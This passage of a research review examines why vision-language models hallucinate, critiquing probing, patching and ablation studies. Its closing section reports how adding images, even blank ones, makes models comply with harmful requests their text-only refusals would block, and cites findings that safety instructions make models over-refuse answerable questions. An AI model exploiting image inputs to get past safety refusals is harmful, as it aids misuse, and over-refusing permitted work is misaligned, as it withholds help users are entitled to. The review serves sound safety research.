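where $x$ is the image, $q$ is the question and $p$ gives the probabilities of the next word. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Zhang calls a sample insensitive if the index is below 0.05. On a yes-or-no question, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 78% gives an index of about 0.05, so an "insensitive" answer can still move noticeably.

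The experiment covered LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Idefics3-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. It used the benchmarks POPE, MMVP (pairs of images that are hard to tell apart with CLIP), and HallusionBench (illusions and misleading charts). Depending on the model and the benchmark, 40% to 97% of samples were insensitive.

These figures greatly overstate the rate of utilisation failure, because most insensitive answers are right. On POPE, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. The pattern reversed on MMVP, where it got 15% of the least sensitive questions wrong and 25% of the most sensitive.

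An answer might also stay the same for ordinary reasons. Half of POPE's questions ask about objects that aren't in the picture. If a question asks about a spoon that isn't there, there is nothing to blur, and the answer should stay "no". Zhang's software still marked a region for more than 97% of POPE questions, so it must often have blurred something else, unless the sample left out absent objects. When Zhang blurred the whole image instead in a test on Qwen3-VL, only about 6% of samples were insensitive.

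In this setup, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced a meaningless repeated token on 67% of the POPE questions, and Qwen3-VL did so on 28%. Zhang excluded these outputs from the accuracy figures but not from the sensitivity figures. A model that produces the same meaningless token with and without the blur would look insensitive to the blur for reasons unrelated to vision.

Zhang also found that the six models tended to be insensitive on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, and suggested that this is because their vision encoders were pretrained in similar ways. That may be part of the explanation, but any model should be insensitive when the object is absent or when the rest of the scene is enough to answer the question.

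### The encoder "gap"

To test whether the encoders had encoded the blur, Zhang trained a linear probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clean ones. On a pool of insensitive samples, the probes were 72% to 79% accurate, while the models' top answers changed on 2% to 11% of the same samples. Zhang subtracted the second number from the first, which gave a gap of 0.66 to 0.71, and interpreted the gap as information that the encoder contains but the language model doesn't use in its answers.

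However, the probe detects blur rather than the answer to the question. Blur shouldn't change the answer to a question about an apple's colour, so the language model can ignore blur that the encoder registers and still correctly answer "green". The experiment therefore shows that the models often ignore a change in the image, but not that they ignore evidence for the right answer.

The subtraction also exaggerates the difference, because a probe that guessed at random would be right half the time, while a model that ignored the blur would change none of its answers. With 6% of answers changed, a probe that guessed at random would still produce a gap of 0.44.

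The pool contains only 83 images, so the change rates of 2% and 11% correspond to two and nine images. Zhang chose these images because Qwen3-VL's output had barely changed on them, so that model's low change rate is largely a result of the selection. The other five models' rates, from 6% to 11%, are more informative.

The most convincing cases are 11 questions across the three benchmarks that Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5 all answered confidently but wrongly. These questions were also among the ones each model was least sensitive to. In some cases, the models denied that an object in plain view was there. These look like utilisation failures, but confirming that would require a probe for the object itself.

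### Where the right count appears and disappears

Edited images give a cleaner test because the edit changes the correct answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs such as an ordinary ostrich and one with a third leg in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. Their term "visual ignorance" means much the same as a utilisation failure. Across 197 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same answer after the edit.

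They then trained a probe at each layer to predict a count from 1 to 9, using the vector at the last position of the prompt. The training images came from a different dataset and included only those the model had counted correctly. They applied the probes to edited images on which the model had given the familiar answer, such as two legs for the ostrich. The probe at some intermediate layer gave the correct count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The familiar count took over in later layers.

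This is direct evidence that the right answer can be readable partway through a computation that ends in the wrong one. The percentages are harder to interpret, because a count qualifies if its probability passes 50% at any of several layers, and the probabilities in individual examples rise and fall a lot. The edited count is also often close to the familiar one, so a probe that sometimes confuses two with three would produce some of these cases too. It would help to know how often an equally close but wrong count, such as one leg, passes the same threshold.

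Next, they asked whether changes inside the model predict changes in its output. For pair $p$ and layer $l$, let $s$ be the probe's score for the edited count minus its score for the familiar count, and let $t$ be the same difference in the model's own output. The internal and output changes caused by the edit are

$$u_{p,l} = s_{p,l}^{\text{edited}} - s_{p,l}^{\text{normal}}, \qquad M_p = t_p^{\text{edited}} - t_p^{\text{normal}}$$

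In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, an internal change one standard deviation larger was associated with an output change that was only 0.12 larger on average across layers 12 to 23, but 0.88 larger across layers 24 to 35. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, the link between internal and output changes was also weak in the early and middle layers and strong in the late ones, though it became strong at different depths.

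Strong links at the end are almost guaranteed, because the model computes its output directly from the last position's final vector. The weak links in the middle suggest that information about the edit can be readable at the last position even when it has little to do with the model's final answer.

### Swapping vectors between the two images

To test causation, Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the ordinary image and replaced the last position's vector at one layer with the vector from a run on the edited image. They measured how much each swap increased the edited count's lead over the familiar one. Swaps in the middle layers had almost no effect. The effect began to appear around layers 21 to 23, then jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27. Nearly all of the jump came from that layer's attention sublayer.

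Swapping the final vector reproduces the whole difference between the two runs, and it moved the lead by only 0.301 on average, which multiplies the odds of the edited count by about 1.35. Adding a leg to the ostrich therefore barely changes the output.

It's less clear that the last position already held the information and the model didn't use it until layer 27. Each swap changed only that position and left the image positions as they were for the ordinary picture, so after a swap at layer 15, later attention steps could read the ordinary picture again and overwrite the change. The jump at layer 27 may mean that much of the information relevant to the answer doesn't reach the last position until then. Swapping the image positions too would help determine whether the information arrives late or is there earlier but used late.

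A fine-tuning experiment agrees with the probe results. Zhou and colleagues trained only the language model on pairs from this collection, and its accuracy on the images they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. They didn't change the encoder, so its output must have contained something that distinguished the images. But the training and analysis pairs came from the same collection, so the model may have partly memorised which pictures had been edited.

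### Benchmarks reward answers that survive blurring

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks penalise models for ignoring visual detail. They blurred whole images in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were unrecognisable, and counted the answers that never changed. Averaged over twelve benchmarks, these made up 32.2% of answers for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

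On RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't make out the picture could produce these results even if it used the clear images perfectly well. It would keep nearly all its answers about absent objects and lose nearly all its correct answers about present ones. About half of its answers would stay the same, most of those would be correct, and overall accuracy would fall to a little over 50%. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model answered without using the images.

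The text-only results are better evidence that the benchmarks are too easy to guess. Without images, the three models scored between 34% and 38% across the twelve benchmarks, although some of that comes from chance on multiple-choice questions.

### Reading the answer from the image vectors

The studies described so far test whether evidence for a word or a number is present. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) instead tried to do the whole task with the model's image vectors. It used the value vectors at the image positions, which the text positions copy when they attend to the image, and worked mostly with LLaVA-OneVision 7B.

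In one task, the model sees a painting and has to choose which of two others shares its style. Liu and colleagues averaged the value vectors for each painting and picked the option whose average had the higher cosine similarity to the first painting's. They used the same method for a second task, on general visual similarity. In a third task, they matched points between two images, such as the same part of two different animals, by finding the most similar vector. The last column below is calculated from their results.

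| Task | Chance | Model wrong | Model wrong, vectors right | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points | 25% | 64.0% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Art style | 50% | 46.2% | 33.3% | 72% |
| Visual similarity | 50% | 20.7% | 18.5% | 89% |

On art style, the model was right 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a simple comparison of its own image vectors was right 81% of the time. On visual similarity, the model got few cases wrong, and comparing the vectors gave the right answer in most of them.

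On matching points, however, the vectors were right on only 12% of the model's errors, below the 25% expected from guessing, so there is little sign that the model held the right answer and failed to use it. The shares for the other two tasks should be lowered to account for lucky guesses. If the vectors contained the answer for some of the errors and were right half the time on the rest, they contained it for about 44% of the errors on art style and 79% on visual similarity.

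By comparing the vectors directly, the researchers also did part of the task themselves, because they had already decided which images to compare and how. The model has to work this out from the question, so it may encode the style of each painting well and still have no reliable way to compare them. This is a utilisation failure under the usual definition, but it differs from a case where "green" is available to the model and it answers "red".

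Two other studies from 2025 support the general picture. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues) found that vision-language models can do worse than visual encoders alone. Veikherman and colleagues cite it as showing that information easily recovered from the encoder's intermediate layers may fail to influence the answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) examines the disconnect between where a model attends and whether it answers correctly.

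### How far the estimates extend

The studies agree that open-weight models often give wrong answers even when evidence for the right one is readable inside them. They don't agree on a rate because they count different things. Veikherman and colleagues estimate a share of all errors on attribute questions. Zhou and colleagues count only errors in which the model gave the familiar answer to an edited image, and Zhang also counts correct answers. Liu and colleagues' results differ greatly between tasks, which is a good reason not to apply the 84.4% to other kinds of question.

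Their results also differ on where in the language model the evidence is strongest. VELens generally found more of it towards the upper layers. Liu and colleagues found that the value vectors outlined objects best around layers 14 and 15 of LLaVA-OneVision, and much less well soon after. The two results are compatible if the model gradually turns spatial detail into something closer to words, because a probe for one kind of evidence could then miss the other.

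None of these studies estimates how often a model holds the right evidence and fails to use it when the question is about relations between objects. Detecting a cat and a dog separately doesn't establish which is on the left, so VELens would need a way to test pairs of regions together. Veikherman and colleagues say that questions about a whole scene, such as whether a street is crowded, would also need a new kind of probe. Questions that need outside knowledge are harder still, because a model that can't name the company that made a car may have missed the badge, or may have read it and not known the company.

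None of them measures the split for objects that a model invents either, which is the error that CHAIR and much of POPE were designed to catch. Encoded evidence is harder to define here, because the right answer depends on something being absent. When a model adds a knife to its description of a picture of an apple, there is no patch where a probe could look for "no knife". Researchers could instead test whether any visual token wrongly favours "knife". If one does, the error was already in the model's representation of the image; otherwise, the knife probably came from the language model.

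## Which parts of the model push the answer away from the image?

If a model describes a knife beside an apple, and no visual token favours "knife", some part of the language model must have raised the word's score. Researchers look for that part by changing attention heads and MLP sublayers while the model answers. They have found small groups of heads that push the answer towards a false statement in the prompt, or towards stored knowledge such as the usual colour of a strawberry. The evidence that specific components are responsible is weaker when a model mentions an absent object without such a cue. The largest study of these errors proposes that different models share a "hallucination pathway", but its results also fit a simpler explanation, that the suppressed components just make the model more likely to answer "yes".

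### Sorting components into two pathways

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and InternVL3 (8B and 14B). They gave each model 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial split. They then measured each component's indirect effect on the correct answer's lead by patching one attention or MLP sublayer at a time into a run with noised visual tokens.

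They then compared each component's effect on questions the model had answered correctly with its effect on questions where the model had hallucinated. They kept components whose difference was statistically significant and larger than 0.3 standard deviations. They assigned components with a larger effect on correct answers to the "visual grounding pathway" and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers to the "hallucination pathway".

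Between 26 and 48 components passed in each model. In LLaVA, 48 of the 64 sublayers passed, so the two pathways together make up most of the language model. Of those 48, 30 were in the hallucination pathway. InternVL3-8B had 21 grounding components and only six hallucination components.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models share a broad layout but differ in detail. Hallucination components tend to lie in the early layers and at both ends of the network, and grounding components in the middle and late layers. Layer-by-layer correlations between models were weak (at most 0.33 in absolute value), and the two InternVL models were no more alike than unrelated models.

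The evidence for the shared layout is fairly weak, because it rests on tests that found no significant difference between models and there were few components to compare. There are also prominent exceptions. Llama's three strongest grounding components are all in the first third of the network, and Qwen's three strongest hallucination components are all in the last tenth.

It's also unclear which mistakes went into the "hallucinated" group. Liu and colleagues describe these mistakes as false "yes" answers about absent objects, and report a rate of 13.4% for LLaVA. In their later tests on the same split, LLaVA said "yes" to only 5.0% of absent objects, while its overall error rate was 11.5%. For all five models, the reported hallucination rate is within two percentage points of the overall error rate. The group may therefore include cases where the model missed an object that was present,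 which made up most of LLaVA's errors in the later tests.

### Does the grounding pathway change sides?

Restoring a grounding component moved the answer towards the correct one when the model had answered correctly, by 0.13 to 1.59 logits on average depending on the model, but away from it when the model had hallucinated, by 0.07 to 1.08 logits. Liu and colleagues call this reversal a polarity flip. They infer that when the model hallucinates, the grounding components have become aligned with its non-visual output, and that visual evidence isn't missing or weak.

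But the experiment could produce a flip even if the components did the same job every time. Patching restores values from the clean run, and on hallucinated questions the clean run is wrong. Suppose the noise leaves "yes" and "no" tied, and restoring a component always moves the answer 30% of the way from the noised run to the clean one. Restoring it then moves the answer 0.6 towards "no" if the clean run correctly favours "no" by 2, but 0.6 towards "yes" if the clean run wrongly favours "yes" by 2.

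This could explain nearly all of the flip. Averaged over the five models, 71% of the grounding components' effects were positive on correct answers. If every effect changed sign on hallucinated answers, 29% would be positive, and the actual figure was 26%. The average effects were also only 37% to 68% as large on hallucinated answers, which would make sense if models are less confident when they are wrong. Dividing each effect by the total effect for the same question would remove the artefact, because the component in the example would then score 30% both times. Liu and colleagues normalise the effects when they sort the components, but their figures for the flip appear to be raw.

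The conclusion about visual evidence doesn't follow either. If the encoder had encoded a smudge as a knife, the grounding components would pass that error on and show the same flip. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a representation failure from a utilisation failure.

Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure how much each layer adds to the correct answer's lead. In four of the five models, the grounding layers raised this lead when the model answered correctly and lowered it when it hallucinated. This result has a similar problem, because the layers' contributions add up to the final lead. When the final answer is wrong, the layers that normally contribute most to the lead are likely to lower it.

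The hallucination components seem to push weakly against whichever answer the model gives, which doesn't fit their name. On correct answers, restoring them moved the answer slightly or moderately away from the correct one in all five models. On hallucinated answers, restoring them moved the answer towards the correct one in four models, though by only 0.01 to 0.22 logits, and towards the error in InternVL3-8B.

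Liu and colleagues also claim that the components within each pathway are redundant, meaning that they carry copies of the same information. Their evidence is that restoring a whole pathway had, on average, only 32% of the effect they got by adding up the sizes of the individual effects and ignoring their signs. By this measure, two independent components with effects of +1 and −1 would look completely redundant, because their joint effect would be 0 and their summed size 2. Most of the pathways have both positive and negative effects, so some of the apparent redundancy must be cancellation.

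### What happens when the hallucination pathway is turned down

The most direct test is to weaken the hallucination components while the model answers. Liu and colleagues multiplied the components' outputs by 0.25 in Qwen and by 0.5 in the other models. In LLaVA, halving the outputs of all 30 components lowered accuracy by 9 points, so they halved only the ten strongest. The share of absent objects for which the models answered "yes" fell by 40% to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most 2 points.

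These percentages are based on few cases. LLaVA's rate fell from 5.0% to 3.0%, or from 10 questions to 6. Halving only its three or five strongest components raised the rate to 6.5%, or 13 questions.

The small change in accuracy also hides a cost. If half of the questions are about objects that are present, as is standard in POPE, the published accuracies imply how many of those objects the models missed:

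| Model | False "yes" answers, before → after | Missed objects, before → after | All errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21 → 10 | 38 → 54 | 59 → 64 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 10 → 6 | 36 → 40 | 46 → 46 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 46 → 11 | 30 → 66 | 76 → 77 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39 → 14 | 19 → 54 | 58 → 68 |
| InternVL3-14B | 31 → 18 | 17 → 31 | 48 → 49 |

In every model, the number of missed objects rose by at least as much as the number of false "yes" answers fell. Llama gave 35 fewer false "yes" answers but missed 36 more objects. Requiring a higher score before accepting a "yes" would have much the same effect, without making the model better at telling present objects from absent ones.

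(The counts for LLaVA and InternVL3-14B are out of 400 questions. Liu and colleagues say that all the results come from 400 held-out questions, but the other three models' percentages only fit 500. They seem to include the 100 questions used to choose the scaling factor. With only four factors to choose from, this probably made little difference.)

As a control, they scaled down the same number of randomly chosen components in three of the models. This raised the rate of false "yes" answers by 0.7 to 7.2 points, so the effect depends on which components they weaken. The control is good evidence that the targeted components favour "yes" on these questions, but not that they specifically produce hallucinations, because components that favour "yes" whatever the picture shows would give the same result.

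Liu and colleagues also turned down the grounding pathway. Removing it reduced accuracy to chance in every model, and four of the five then answered "no" to everything. They see this as proof that the two pathways do different jobs. But in InternVL3-14B, halving the grounding pathway cut false "yes" answers from 10 to 4 out of 50 and raised accuracy from 87% to 89%. False "yes" answers fell by a larger proportion than when they halved the hallucination pathway in the same model, although this result comes from only 100 questions.

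### Do relation and attribute errors share the pathway?

Liu and colleagues applied the same changes, without further tuning, to AMBER's questions about existence, relations and attributes. The table shows the relative fall in false "yes" answers:

| Model | Existence | Relation | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% | 36% | negligible |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 15% | 6% | rate rose |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 42% | 47% | 23% |
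| InternVL3-8B | 15% | 39% | 17% |
| InternVL3-14B | negligible | rate rose | 3% |

They suggest that relation errors, like invented objects, come mainly from language priors, while attribute errors may come from imprecise visual features. Relation errors fell substantially in three models, and attribute errors changed little in the other two and in Qwen. However, they used only AMBER questions whose correct answer is "no", so a general shift towards answering "no" would look like successful transfer.

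The same shift in scores could still affect the question types differently. If a model's false "yes" answers about relations are often close to the threshold, a small shift will reverse many of them. Qwen and InternVL3-8B also improved much more on relations than on existence, which is odd because Liu and colleagues used questions about existence to find the components. Testing questions whose correct answer is "yes" would help settle whether a shift in scores explains the improvement.

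The proposed explanation for attribute errors also conflicts with estimates from Veikherman and colleagues. Their probe detected evidence for the right attribute on most of the errors made by LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Attribute errors could still involve different components, but imprecise visual features may not be the reason.

### Tracing objects that are in the picture

Knowing how a model normally recognises an object helps us understand what goes wrong when it invents one. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied recognition in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, using 500 COCO photographs and asking only about objects that were present. They added noise to the image itself, then restored one component in one layer for one group of positions, such as the object's visual tokens, its name in the question, or the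 last position. The recovery rate is the share of the lost probability of "yes" that this restoration brought back.

Attention sublayers in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last position. The last position's attention to the object's visual tokens and to its name also rose sharply around layer 15. For the MLPs, the most important positions were the object's visual tokens in the early layers, then its name in the question, and finally the last position in the late layers. Attention knockout suggested that information follows the same route in LLaVA-1.5.

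Li and colleagues then tried to strengthen this flow. They took the attention outputs $a^{(k)}$ at the last position from the three layers with the highest recovery rates, $R_k$, and added them to later layers:

$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \lambda \sum_{k<l} R_k\, a^{(k)}$$

They did the same for the MLPs and rescaled each result to its original length. On adversarial POPE, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.2%. Restricting the method to the first ten layers gave 78.5%, and restricting it to the last ten gave 80.4%, which supports the claim that the middle layers matter most. Whether the method is applied to attention or MLPs matters less, since either alone gave about 85%.

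Unlike turning down the hallucination pathway, this seems to have reduced both kinds of error. Judging by the published accuracy and F1 scores, LLaVA said "yes" to about 9% of absent objects instead of 15%, while its recall of present ones rose from 73% to 79%. The starting recall is unusually low, though. Shu and colleagues measured 89.7% for the same model on the same split, so the size of the gain may depend on the set-up.

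The tracing experiment doesn't locate the source of invented objects. Because every correct answer was "yes", a component that favours "yes" for any clear image would have a high recovery rate even if it carried no information about the object. Tracing questions about absent objects as well would distinguish such a component from one that does carry this information.

### Attention heads that copy a false prompt

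Sometimes the error is in the prompt. If a user asks for a description of "the four waterlilies" and the picture has three, the model may describe four. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied such errors in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B. They first asked the model how many objects were in each picture and kept only the pictures where it counted correctly. They then asked it to describe one to five more objects than the picture contained.

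With two to four objects, the models repeated the false number roughly 20% to 40% of the time, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, they often repeated it 80% to 90% of the time, however large the exaggeration. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less confident of the true count for larger groups, even when they got it right, so they seem to follow the prompt more often when the visual evidence is weak. Across individual images, the link between low confidence and following the prompt was moderate in Qwen and Janus-Pro but slight in LLaVA-OneVision.

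To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output at every position with its average over all positions, which removes anything specific to one word or patch. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the false count to the true one. They then removed the top three heads together in Qwen and the top ten in the other two models, with these results:

| Model | Repeats false count, before → after | Gives true count, before → after | Repeats false colour, before → after |
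|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% → 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% | 99.0% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% → 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% | 79.7% → 20.3% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% → 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% | 85.2% → 44.6% |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers lowered the share of false counts by only 2 to 6 points. The colour results are a stronger test, because Rudman and colleagues had chosen the heads using only the counting task. In the colour task, they asked the models to describe, for example, a purple banana when the banana in the picture was yellow. Some of the improvement came from answers that mentioned no colour, but the share of answers naming the right colour rose from 1% to 79% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 20% to 70% in Qwen and from 15% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

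The most important heads were in the first layer, before the language model had done much to combine the image with the text. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use different vision encoders but are built on the same language model, Qwen2. They shared their top two heads and five of their top ten. Two random sets of ten heads would rarely share even one, so these heads probably come from the language model rather than from training on images. Running the same test on Qwen2 with a false statement in text alone would help confirm this.

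How the heads pass on the false number is still unclear. The top head in LLaVA-OneVision mostly attends to nearby text, while the top head in Janus-Pro mostly attends to image positions. None of the top heads showed a clear peak of attention on the number. Removing the heads also made other heads attend more to the image, which may explain some of the improvement.

These heads don't seem to explain ordinary object errors. Removing them left accuracy on POPE unchanged in LLaVA-OneVision and raised it by one point in Qwen and Janus-Pro. A POPE question names an object but doesn't claim it is there, so the model has no false claim to copy. Direct counting accuracy also barely changed in Qwen and Janus-Pro, but rose by about four points in LLaVA-OneVision.

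### When the image contradicts stored knowledge

What a model learned in training can also pull its answer away from the image, but often the image overrides that knowledge instead. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma 3-12B pictures of strange scenes, each with an unfinished sentence. For a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, the sentence was "The wolf is howling at the". From text alone, both models strongly favoured "moon". With the pictures, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the common-sense word to the one matching the scene in only 27% of examples, and Gemma in only 24%.

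Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP sublayer at the last position. In LLaVA-NeXT, attention sublayers tended to favour the word that matched the picture, especially in the last few layers. MLPs tended to favour the common-sense word, most strongly in the final layer. They then picked the 20 attention heads in each model that most favoured each word, out of 1,024 in LLaVA-NeXT and 768 in Gemma. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favoured the word matching the picture gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with just under 30% for those that favoured the common-sense word and 22% for the average head.

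To test causation, they changed how strongly these heads attended to the image and the text. Reducing attention to the image in the first group and increasing attention to the text in the second moved the models' answers towards common sense, and the opposite changes moved them towards the image. These heads therefore influence the answer, although the models may also rely on other heads in normal use.

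*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports a more detailed test of Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B), LLaVA-NeXT-7B and PaliGemma (3B and 10B). It showed the models recoloured photographs, such as one of a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry is "here" or what colour a strawberry is "usually". When asked for the usual colour, the models were right only 18% to 56% of the time, mostly because they named the colour in the picture instead.

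The team analysed only images for which the model had answered both questions correctly. They patched the last position between the two prompts and identified 2.5% to 4.8% of attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network. When they set these heads' outputs to zero, 68% to 96% of answers to the "usually" question changed from the stored colour to the one in the picture, depending on the model, while only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers to the "here" question changed. The team concludes that models follow the image by default and need these heads to answer from stored knowledge.

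The heads may partly carry the instruction rather than the knowledge. The two prompts give different instructions, so patching between them will also find heads that pass on the word "usually". Without that signal, the model might answer as if the question were about the picture. The logit lens suggests that some heads write the colour into the last position's vector, while others control where information comes from. In Qwen and LLaVA-NeXT, these other heads shift attention between the image and the text, but in PaliGemma the difference is in the content the heads read.

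The two studies' findings may be compatible, even though Ortu and colleagues trace stored knowledge to MLPs and the later study traces it to heads. The logit lens measures only a component's direct effect on the answer, while ablation also includes its effects through later layers. A late MLP could favour "red" only because an earlier head had passed on the request for the usual colour.

Neither result shows that models generally ignore knowledge in favour of the image, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually gave the familiar count for the three-legged ostrich and similar pictures. A strawberry's colour covers much of the picture, whereas an extra leg is a small detail that the model also has to count. The outcome may depend on how strong the visual evidence is, as it seems to with false prompts. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* analysed only correct answers, so it's unknown whether the same heads are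 responsible when a model wrongly calls a green apple red.

### Can the shape of the computation reveal an error?

Transcoders offer a way to look for errors without choosing the responsible components in advance. As well as testing which image patches matter in Gemma 3-4B, Damianos and colleagues asked whether graphs of active features look different when the model hallucinates. They used 150 questions from HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark, with 50 correct answers and 100 hallucinated ones, as labelled by OpenAI's GPT-5. They described each graph with five numbers:

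| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps in a path | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Layers a path spans | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Distance between positions along a path | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature activity | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Share of activity in the strongest feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |

The last three differences were statistically significant but small. Entropy measures how widely activity is spread over features. The entropy values correspond to about 42 equally active features for correct answers and 41 for hallucinated ones.

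A simple classifier using all five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the random baseline. Chance is 0.5, so the baseline's score gives some idea of how noisy results are with 150 examples. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 60%. The five numbers may contain a real signal, but it is too weak to identify individual errors reliably.

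It may also have little to do with how hallucinations arise. The classifier's most influential measure was the distance between positions, which depends partly on how long the question and answer are. If the hallucinated answers were shorter, for example, that alone could reduce the distance. Damianos and colleagues don't report comparing answers of equal length, and they didn't change the graphs to see whether the hallucinations would stop.

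The features are also hard to interpret individually. The researchers counted how many different text tokens activated each feature across 10,000 examples from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. Only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer responded to a single token. About half responded to 21 to 100 tokens, and 45 responded to all 2,413 tokens in the test. The researchers conclude that the features don't have single meanings.

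This test is stricter than it needs to be, because a feature for fruit should respond to "apple", "pear" and "banana" and would still have one meaning. But a feature that responds to every token can't represent any particular thing in the picture. A path through such a feature may help predict the answer without showing which idea led the model to it.

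## Why does safety training lapse when an image is added?

A language model that refuses a harmful request in text may comply when the same request comes with an image. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with VLSafe, a dataset that pairs harmful questions with harmless photographs that aren't needed to answer them. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the questions on their own and to 61.5% with the photographs. With blank images, it still did so for 56.9%.

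A blank image contains nothing to misread, and the whole request is in the text, so these failures concern whether the model should answer and have little to do with how accurately it reads the image. Conversely, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) found in *When Safety Overrides Vision* that safety instructions can make a model decline image questions it otherwise answers correctly, even though the visual evidence is still available inside the model.

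Liu and colleagues argue that an image moves the model's internal state outside the range that its safety training covered. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) claim more specifically that the image moves the state along the direction separating unsafe requests from safe ones, so the model represents a harmful request as safer than it is. Liu's team built a correction called CMRM based on its explanation, and Zou and Kang's team built one called ShiftDC based on theirs.

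### Newer models also refuse less

*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of 972 harmful requests from the benchmark MM-SafetyBench, one in text alone and one in which an image carries part of the meaning.

| Model | Refuses text version | Refuses image version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% |
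| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

The problem also occurs in Llama-3.2-Vision, which takes in images through cross-attention, so it doesn't depend on placing visual tokens among the words. Refusals fell by 32 points in Qwen2.5-VL, whose parts were all trained together on image questions, so this training evidently isn't enough to prevent the loss.

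GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash judged that the two versions had the same intent in at least 97% of the harmful pairs. Depending on the model tested, 83% to 98% of the answers that weren't refusals addressed the harmful request at least in part. The tested models therefore usually understood the request, although they may not have recognized that it was harmful.

### Did visual training erase the refusals?

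The simplest explanation is that training on images overwrites the language model's safety training, and there is some evidence for this. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) reports that LLaMA-2-Chat-7B became less safe on text-only requests as its visual training progressed, even when the training data were safe. The model mostly kept its other language abilities.

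*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original Vicuna. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, LLaVA answered 26.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 9.5% for Vicuna. It also answered 91.2% of the harmless requests, compared with 74.0% for Vicuna. Much of the change may therefore come from LLaVA refusing fewer requests of all kinds, including harmless ones that Vicuna had wrongly refused. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the share answered rose only from 3.3% to 6.5%. This may be why Zou and colleagues cite other work that found little damage to the language model.

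Damage of this kind can't by itself explain why safety training lapses when an image is added, because LLaVA has the same weights with and without an image. It refused nearly all the VLSafe questions in text, so visual training had left those refusals in place. Visual training could still contribute by teaching the model to answer requests that come with images. The *MMAligner* paper cites earlier work that closed the safety gap by adding examples of refusal to this training, as we would expect if learning to answer such requests were part of the cause.

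### CMRM moves the state back towards text

Liu and colleagues first examined the top layer's output vector at the last input position in three models that use Vicuna (LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 13B and ShareGPT4V). When they reduced these vectors to two dimensions, those for inputs with images were clearly separate from those for text alone, even when the image was blank. This shows that images change the model's state, but not that the change causes unsafe answers. Any model that responds to images would probably show some separation.

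CMRM tests causation by reversing the change. Let $h_o$ be the vector for the original request and image, $h_c$ the vector for the same request with a meaningless image, and $h_t$ the vector for the request alone. The corrected vector is

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha(h_t - h_c)$$

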